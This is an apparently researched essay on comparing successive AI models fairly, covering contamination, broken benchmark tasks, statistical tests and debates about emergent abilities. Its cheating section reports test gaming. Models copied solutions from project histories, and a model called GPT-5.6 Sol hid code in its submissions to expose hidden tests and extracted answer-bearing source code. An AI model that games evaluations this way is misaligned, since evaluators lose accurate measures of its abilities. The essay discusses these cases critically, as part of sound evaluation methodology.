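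It's safer to use problems whose answers didn't exist when the developer trained the model. Epoch AI tests models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. As of October 29, 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of these problems, so the models can't have memorised the solutions. Once the solutions are public, though, a later version may learn them in training, and the solved problems will no longer be a fair test of both versions.

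### Practice on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score without showing the model any test questions. If it knows that testers use multiple-choice exams, for example, it can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task". They argue that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of practice, though they don't consider it misconduct.

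Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, against the computing power used in its pretraining. Newer models seemed to get more accuracy out of the same computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on relevant tasks before testing it, so that all had practised. After this training, old and new models followed the same curve. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, and most apparent cases of sudden emergence disappeared.

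The newer models may still have been better, because models trained with more computing power scored higher, as the curve predicts. Only the extra advantage that newer models seemed to have at equal computing power disappeared. The first version of the paper dates from July 2024, so its results don't show how much of the progress since then is due to practice.

Practice can give a model a real skill, so I think the adjustment may remove something users care about, which is a reason to report the unadjusted scores too. But if a little practice is enough to bring the old version level with the new one, the old version was already close to having the ability, and the raw scores exaggerate how much is new.

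A drawback of equal practice is that somebody has to find suitable training data for every benchmark. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a method that needs no separate training set. Each model first trains on a single example from the benchmark, then practises on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning. The paper tested this on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematical word problems. Model rankings differed considerably between the two before the practice and were much more consistent after it.

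Consistent rankings suggest that some of the earlier disagreement came from unequal familiarity with the two tests. But the rankings might also agree because the method favours models that learn quickly from a little extra training on both benchmarks. Both methods require the tester to train the models, which outsiders often can't do with commercial ones.

### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can also mislead because some of its tasks are faulty. In the audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One task required a function named exactly `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%,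 the tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description.

By this count, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are close to impossible for a model that hasn't seen the answers, so the highest realistic score is around 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. If a new version had scored 90%, contamination would have been a more likely explanation than better programming. The ceiling can also hide gains, since two versions that both score about 80% may differ a lot on harder work.

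OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). This time the auditors also found many tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such tests because it started from tasks that a model had failed.

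The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Broken tasks may have inflated that rise, but they can't account for all of it unless the audit missed a lot of faults. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, perhaps by guessing, remembering the answer or benefiting from a lenient test. If the early model passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the later model passed them all, that would explain 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 would have to come from sound tasks.

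Faulty answer keys cause a similar problem in mathematics. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the original FrontierMath set after an audit. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected set but all scored higher. A tester who compares an old version's score on the original set with a new version's score on the corrected one will therefore overstate the gain. If she has kept the results for each problem, she can avoid this by comparing the two versions only on the problems that didn't change.

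### Cheating

A model sometimes passes a task without solving it. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history later than the reported problem when it runs the older benchmark, as its *SWE-bench Verified* describes. More generally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test and look for the answers instead of working them out.

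A tester who can't prevent cheating has to decide how to score it, and that decision can affect the result more than the model's behaviour does. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it exposed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

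METR's standard practice is to count attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding these attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

It isn't obvious which rule is right. Counting cheating as success seems worst, because finding the answer key is a different ability from writing the software. Counting it as failure probably underestimates Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts fits the definition of capability best, because an attempt to steal the answer isn't an attempt at the task. But discarding them left METR without data for several of the longest tasks, which made the interval very wide.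 METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks.

A successor to Sol could have the same ability but be less inclined to cheat. Under METR's standard rule, its horizon would probably rise, because it would honestly complete some of the tasks that Sol failed by cheating. If cheating counted as success, its horizon would fall. A tester comparing the two would have to use the same rule for both and publish how often each cheated. She would also have to keep the instructions the same, since METR believes that their wording affects how often models cheat.

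### When the old version is gone

All of this works only if the tester can still run the old version. Once a company withdraws access to a model, outsiders have only the scores they already recorded. If they later change the test, they can't find out how the old version would have done on the new one.

Tests change often enough that two versions of a model may not have taken the same one. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified all at once. Scores rose significantly, so earlier results were no longer comparable. Epoch reran only the most important models, and its default graph now leaves out the older results. A model that Epoch didn't rerun has no score on the upgraded test, even though it may be the obvious baseline for its successor.

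Access can also end before everyone has tested a model. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic then withdrew the model. While a model is unavailable, nobody outside the company can fill in a missing result.

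Saved answers help when the grading needs to be corrected. In January 2026 Epoch AI found errors in two FrontierMath problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch regraded the saved answers. The other had an error in the question itself, so Epoch had to run every model that had scored above 10% on that tier on the corrected question. Saved answers can't show what a retired model would have done with a different question, a larger budget or a better prompt.

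The tester can also run the new version under the old conditions if she has kept the old harness, prompts, questions and grader. This gives a like-for-like comparison, although the old questions may have leaked and the old harness may hold the new version back. It also doesn't show whether the old version could have done better with more help, which can only be tested by someone who still has its weights. If the weights were published, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can do this. Otherwise only the developer can, if it has kept them, so a promise to keep old weights helps outside testers only if they can also run them.

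## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose a tester runs two versions of a model on the same 200 programming tasks, under the same conditions and with one attempt per task. The old version solves 124 tasks (62%) and the new one solves 136 (68%). The new version may be better at programming, or it may have been lucky. The tester can use statistics to estimate how often luck alone would produce a gap of at least six points, but not to prove which explanation is right.

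### Where the variation comes from

The 200 tasks are only a sample of the problems the tester could have chosen, and a different sample might have suited the old version better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, because testers usually care about the underlying skill rather than those particular questions.

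A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging several attempts per task reduces prediction noise, but reducing data noise requires more tasks.

Prediction noise is considerable for agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two sampling settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Runs still varied when the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, was set to zero, because of rounding and other differences in how servers process requests.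 In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run went straight to one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeated attempts at the normal temperature work better. On the same test, two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than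 two thirds, because the rest is variance between questions.

The grader makes mistakes too, especially if it is another language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that these mistakes can bias a score, and adding tasks doesn't remove the bias. For example, suppose both versions really solve 62% of the tasks, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers from either. If it accepts 90% of the old version's correct answers but 97% of the new one's, perhaps because the new one formats them more clearly, the old version will score about 58% and the new one about 62%.

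A tester who knows the grader's error rates can calculate the true score from the measured one. The gap between the two acceptance rates is 0.85, so for the old version (57.7 − 5) / 0.85 gives 62 again. To estimate those rates she has to check a sample of the grader's verdicts, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that the corrected scores can be unstable if the sample is small. Even a simple grading program can affect the score more than the model does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer, and one model's score on GSM8K went from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs.

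### The standard error of a difference

A standard error measures how far a score would typically land from its long-run average if the tester repeated the test with a fresh draw of tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is 3.43 points for the old version and 3.30 for the new one. If the two versions had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.43² + 3.30²), or about 4.8 points. Dividing the six-point gap by this standard error gives a *z* of about 1.26. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 21% of such tests. This percentage is the *p*-value. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the *p*-value is below 5%.

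But the versions took the same test, and the results for each task contain more information:

| | New version solves it | New version fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version solves it | 106 | 18 |
| Old version fails it | 30 | 46 |

The two versions had the same result on 152 tasks, so the whole difference comes from the other 48. Only the new version solved 30 of those, and only the old one solved 18. The tester can score each task +1 if only the new version solved it, −1 if only the old one did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.06, the six-point gap. The variance is 48/200 − 0.06² = 0.2364, so the paired standard error is √(0.2364 / 200), or 3.4 points. *z* is now about 1.75 and *p* about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 12.7. The method used to calculate it captures the true difference in 95% of repeated tests.

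Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both versions, so some of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Miller calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra runs, but it does need the result for every task, which companies often don't publish. Without those results, the ordinary standard error of one score can often be used instead, because Wang found that it is about the same as the paired standard error of a difference on many benchmarks. Here, both are 3.4 points.

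Another way to analyse the same data is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B. The test ignores tasks that both models pass or both fail, and treats the rest as coin tosses. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about 11% of the time. The exact test is a little more cautious than the normal approximation, but both suggest that the new version is probably better, though the evidence is weak.

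A tester who cares only about gains can use a one-sided test, which would halve the p-value from 0.08 to 0.04. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided McNemar test to look for losses. A one-sided test is legitimate if she chooses the direction before seeing the scores, but choosing it afterwards raises her false alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

### Related tasks

All these formulas assume the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore give less information about the model's ability than ten questions about different passages.

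To allow for this, Miller uses clustered standard errors. For a paired comparison, the tester subtracts the average difference from each task's difference (+1, 0 or −1) and adds up the results within each cluster. The tester then squares these totals, adds them together, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. If the new version's wins are concentrated in a few clusters, those totals are large and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test, one Anthropic model's score had a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one.

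Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a formula from survey research could predict the size of this effect. The formula multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tasks per cluster and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a cluster are, with 1 meaning identical. Qiu used GSM-Symbolic, which turns each of its templates into many similar mathematics problems. When a test drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When it drew ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2.

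If the 200 programming tasks came from 20 software projects, ten from each, and *ρ* for the differences was 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large and the standard error would be 4.7 points instead of 3.4. That would cancel the benefit of pairing. The effect may well be smaller in practice, because Qiu found a typical *ρ* of only 0.034 for scores on SWE-bench Verified. But that figure is for the scores of single models, and the differences between two versions could be more strongly related if the developer had trained the new one mainly on code from a few of the projects.

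Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of clusters. Qiu resampled whole projects to calculate intervals that should contain the right score 95% of the time. With 40 tasks from two projects, the intervals contained it 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because data from a single project can't show how projects differ. Qiu suggests estimating *ρ* from other models' earlier results instead.

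### How many tasks a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gain of a given size if the gain is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, a paired test needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *δ*²

tasks, where *v* is the variance of the differences and *δ* is the gain. With *v* = 0.2364 and *δ* = 0.06, this gives about 515 tasks. Detecting a gain of three points at the same rate of disagreement would take about 2,100.

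The test with 200 tasks was too small. If the true gain is six points, a test of that size has only about a 41% chance of detecting it. Any statistically significant gain would also exaggerate the true one, because with a standard error of 3.4 points, an observed gain must reach about 6.7 points to count as significant.

More attempts per task can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. In a made-up example from Miller with 198 questions, the smallest gain the test can detect with 80% power falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 with ten. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with single attempts, according to Wang. Pairing the two models' results on each problem or averaging over repeated attempts lowers this to about 8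 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, at the typical variation they measured, detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes nine complete runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. However, these runs all use the same 500 tasks, so they show only which agent is better on those tasks. Claiming that an agent is better at programming in general also requires accounting for data noise, which repeated runs don't reveal.

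A tester should fix the number of tasks in advance rather than add tasks until *p* drops below 0.05, unless she uses a method designed for repeated checks, such as the betting test of Richter and colleagues.

### Small samples and zeros

The usual formulas for confidence intervals fail for abilities a model almost never shows, which are often the most interesting ones. These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it even less often on smaller benchmarks.

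The problem is most obvious when the old version never succeeds. If it fails a task in all ten attempts, the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) gives a standard error of zero, as though the tester were certain that the true success rate is zero. An exact calculation instead uses the chance of ten failures in a row, which is (1 − *r*)¹⁰ if the true success rate is *r*. That chance is about 5% when *r* is 26%, so ten failures still allow a success rate of up to 26%, with one-sided 95% confidence. Bringing this limit below 1% would take 299 failures in a row, and the result would still apply to only one prompt and harness.

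An evaluator can use Fisher's exact test to compare two versions on one task. Suppose the old version succeeds in none of ten attempts and the new one in three of ten. If the versions are equally good, the three successes are equally likely to fall on any of the 20 attempts. The chance that all three belong to the new version is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18), about 0.105. Doubling this to include the opposite result gives *p* ≈ 0.21. If the new version succeeds six times, *p* is about 0.011. The new version needs at least five successes for a significant result (*p* < 0.05) when the old one has none.

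Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious with small samples and prefer a Bayesian method. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each version, then updates on the results. For 0 of 10 against 3 of 10, it gives about a 95% probability that the new version is better, which sounds much stronger than the *p* = 0.21 from Fisher's test. The 95% is probably too high, because the starting assumption treats the versions as unrelated and a new version usually resembles the old one. The best response to such a result is to run more attempts. If the same rates held over 20 attempts each (0 successes against 6), Fisher's test would give *p* ≈ 0.02.

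For some tasks, a single success is enough to show an ability. Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because it could hardly have guessed the solution. But the success would not be evidence of whether the old version could solve it too.

### Testing many abilities at once

Developers often compare two versions on dozens of tests. If 100 abilities haven't changed and the tester checks each at the 5% level, about five will appear to have changed by chance. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that *K* models make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so eight checkpoints make 28.

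The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each *p*-value has to be below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real gains hard to find. If each version gets ten attempts and the old one never succeeds, the new one would have to succeed at least nine times to meet that threshold.

Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the *p*-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) made four comparisons on the same 546 cases, and the correction raised one *p*-value from 0.035 to 0.104.

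The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, rather than the chance of having any. With *m* tests, the tester finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, then accepts the results with the *k* smallest *p*-values. The library *evalci* (2026) offers this method and Holm's, and applies them to every comparison the tester ran, including any she might otherwise leave out of the report.

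None of these methods fixes a wrong standard error. *Tacet* (2026) examined 8,911 comparisons between entries on a SWE-bench leaderboard. When every task was treated as independent, 6,467 of the comparisons were still significant after Bonferroni's correction. A tester with clustered tasks has to correct for the clusters as well as for the number of tests.

Naming the hypotheses in advance also helps. Suppose the 200 tasks cover ten kinds of programming, and on database tasks the new version wins all seven of the disagreements. Taken alone, that result has a *p*-value of about 0.016. If the tester had written down beforehand that she expected a gain on databases, it would be fairly good evidence. But if she looked through all ten kinds and picked the most impressive, Bonferroni's correction raises the *p*-value to 0.16. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known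 mechanical limits* (2026) fixed 28 of its 40 comparisons in writing before the main run, labelled the rest exploratory, and reported corrected results both for the 28 and for all 40.

Testers can't predict every new ability, but they can treat an unexpected result as a hypothesis and check it on new tasks instead of discarding it. If 100 unchanged abilities produce five false alarms, on average only about 0.25 of them will pass a second test at the 5% level. The tasks have to be new because the first result may have depended on which tasks were chosen, and rerunning them wouldn't correct for that. For dangerous abilities, a lenient first search followed by a strict second test seems better than a severe correction for multiple tests at the start, which could hide a real gain.

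### When a test finds no difference

With a *p*-value of 0.08, the tester could truthfully report "no significant difference" on the 200 tasks. Readers might conclude that the new version is no better, although the confidence interval includes gains of up to 12.7 points. A smaller test would make such a report even easier to produce, because almost no gain on only 20 tasks would be significant.

To show that two versions are about equally good, she needs an equivalence test. She must choose a margin, the largest difference she considers unimportant, before seeing the results. She then tests whether the new version is better by less than the margin, and whether it is worse by less than the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, she can call the versions equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the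 example, that interval runs from 0.3 to 11.7 points, so she can't call the versions equivalent within a margin of five points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin at which its data show equivalence, which in this example would be 11.7 points.

Proving equivalence takes a lot of data. Singh gives a formula for the number of tasks needed when the true difference is zero:

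*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) / margin)² × *d*

where *d* is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree. For a margin of two points and the example's 24% disagreement, the result is about 3,710 tasks. This is still too few for the 80% power that Singh intends. It gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of succeeding, but both succeed together only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both would take about 5,140 tasks.

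Few people who claim equivalence do anything like this. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, whose weights are stored less precisely, performed as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. The claims may still be true, but readers can't tell how large a loss the tests could have missed.

Conversely, a difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, using an equivalence test with a margin of ten points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but none of these gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all four models passed the equivalence test. A sensible margin depends on the ability being tested. Ten points may be fine for puzzles, but an increase from 0% to 5% in a model's success rate at breaking into a secure computer system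 could be alarming, even though it falls within that margin.

Two models can also get the same score when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Of the 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models that Singh collected, 145 had identical scores, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found changes in both directions between successive versions of small Llama and Qwen models. After allowing for randomness in the answers, it found that performance had reliably improved or worsened on 21% of the questions for one family and 28% for the other.

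Single attempts missed 42% of the reliably changed questions in *Beyond the Mean*, which recommends at least three attempts per question. They can also suggest changes that aren't there. When *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* retested Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed items, the model rejected 8, compared with 9 the first time, but its verdict changed on 7 items. The 18 tasks that only the old version solved in the example may therefore reflect lost abilities or bad luck. The tester could rerun both versions several times on those tasks, but she should expect the old version to do worse than before, because she chose tasks it had solved, some of them by luck.

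## Whether the jump lies in the model or in the metric

Suppose the old version of a model solves 4% of the tasks on a test and the new one solves 74%. If the test is large, chance can't explain the gap. The ability may have appeared suddenly, but if the test gives no credit for nearly correct answers, a modest and steady improvement could produce the same two scores. The difference matters for forecasting, because a developer who can watch a dangerous ability grow has time to prepare for it.

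Most research on this question compares models of different sizes rather than successive versions. Wei and colleagues took several of their examples from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 models showed a rise much like the one in three-digit addition, and Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

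Wei and colleagues warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make gradual progress look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even while the ordinary scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because sharp rises also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

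### Thirty correct tokens

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this warning into a general argument. Suppose a test counts a 30-token answer only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right independently with probability *p* gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 30 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
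|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.98 | 55% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

The number of wrong tokens halves between the first row and the second, but the share of fully correct answers barely changes. That share rises from 4% to 74% when per-token accuracy increases only from 0.90 to 0.99.

Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with the well-known finding that, in a family of similar models, loss usually falls smoothly as the models get larger. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* rises smoothly as a result, the exact-match score will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, while the number of wrong tokens, roughly *L*(1 − *p*) for an answer of *L* tokens, will fall steadily. The independence assumption is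 false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only an approximation.

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. If a question has two options and a model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. However, the average score jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, and otherwise rises gradually.

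Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On the longer answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer), the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored slightly above chance. The original tests had too few questions to distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

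"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely mostly on published results for BIG-Bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of claimed cases that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% arose under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. That figure would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those two metrics anyway, and some other metrics, such as the gender bias scores, seem relevant to only a few tasks. LaMDA's outputs were available, which allowed a more direct test. The researchers used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump in multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared.

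The researchers also produced jumps on purpose, using small networks that compress and rebuild images. Larger networks performed steadily better than smaller ones. But when the researchers counted only images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain network size.

These results show that scoring can create an apparent jump and that it probably did so in several famous cases. They don't show that every jump is an illusion, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

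### A threshold that survives graded scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints throughout training on 12 datasets. At equal loss, the three models performed about equally well. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training, largely followed the same curves of performance against loss.

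On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese), it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 11%.

To find out whether the scoring had created this threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but that improvement doesn't show knowledge of the subject. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four options. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while a model that puts 100% on a wrong answer scores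 2. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 by spreading its probability more evenly, and only a score below 0.75 requires some knowledge of the subject. Some of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves could have the same explanation, so a tester who plots a graded measure needs to mark the score that a guesser would get.

This is good evidence that all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain the threshold on the two exams. The mathematics results are weaker evidence because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match. Even on the exams, performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps.

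The threshold might also mark the point at which models learn to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than when they learn the subjects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after a little practice, improvement starts at much smaller model sizes, which fits this explanation. But RACE, a reading test with a similar format, showed no threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU shows one because it is harder.

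A developer can't look for a loss of 2.2 in its own training logs, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Losses from different developers therefore aren't comparable. Losses from two versions by the same developer may not be comparable either if the developer changed the data between them.

### When only a complete answer counts

A jump that graded scoring smooths out may still matter to the people who use the model. A program with one wrong token may not run, and an attack on a computer system may fail if one step is wrong. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that a smoother metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in the original score, and that the original score is usually what people care about.

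In the table, a model whose success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 goes from nearly useless to fairly reliable on a 30-step task. It would be accurate to say both that the model improved steadily and that a usable ability appeared over a short period. The graded measure is better for forecasting, while the all-or-nothing measure better reflects what the model can be used for.

Partial credit can also hide a real change. For the sum 4,731 + 2,846 = 7,577, a model that adds each column separately and never carries would answer 6,577, which has three of the four digits right. Learning to carry would enable the model to add multi-digit numbers correctly, but would raise its digit score on this sum only from 75% to 100%.

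If a model learns a thousand small skills, each abruptly but at a different time, its average score will rise smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that every ability improves smoothly.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for abrupt changes on single tasks. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models with many saved checkpoints. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten separately trained models of each. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in its prompt.

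The probability of the correct next token, a graded measure, stayed very low for much of the training and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. The jump usually came earlier in larger models, and some of the smallest models never learned the task.

Part of the sharpness could still come from the graph, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% looks flat on an ordinary scale. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task in which each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits. The loss itself fell in steps, and the sharp drops corresponded to particular output bits. In the Pythia models, they copied the later checkpoint's attention patterns (which determine what earlier tokens the model draws on) into the checkpoint before the jump, which recovered most of the missing performance.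 That is strong evidence of a change inside the model, at least for these simple tasks. It is much less certain whether large models learn complicated abilities in the same way.

The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* seems right to conclude that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported cases of emergence.

### Two runs of the same recipe

A jump can also appear because researchers trained only one model of each size. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the seed.

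At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. But a researcher who trained only one model per size might get a failure at one size and a success at the next, and conclude that the increase in size had produced the ability. With other random seeds, she might see a smooth trend.

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a graded measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found the two clusters, so the scoring didn't create them. They also found a real threshold in model size. No model below it succeeded, but some just above it did very well. Most models succeeded only at sizes well above the threshold, so a single run per size would probably have put it too high.

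To test something closer to a commercial model, researchers took the open model Qwen2.5 0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above chance. A version three times the size did so consistently at only 10%.

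This experiment is weaker evidence about capability than the addition experiment. The models that scored near zero failed to answer in the required format, so they may have been able to answer some of the questions correctly. The 80 copies also shared most of their starting weights, so they weren't independent training runs. Nobody has published a similar experiment on the largest models, because training one even twice is so expensive.

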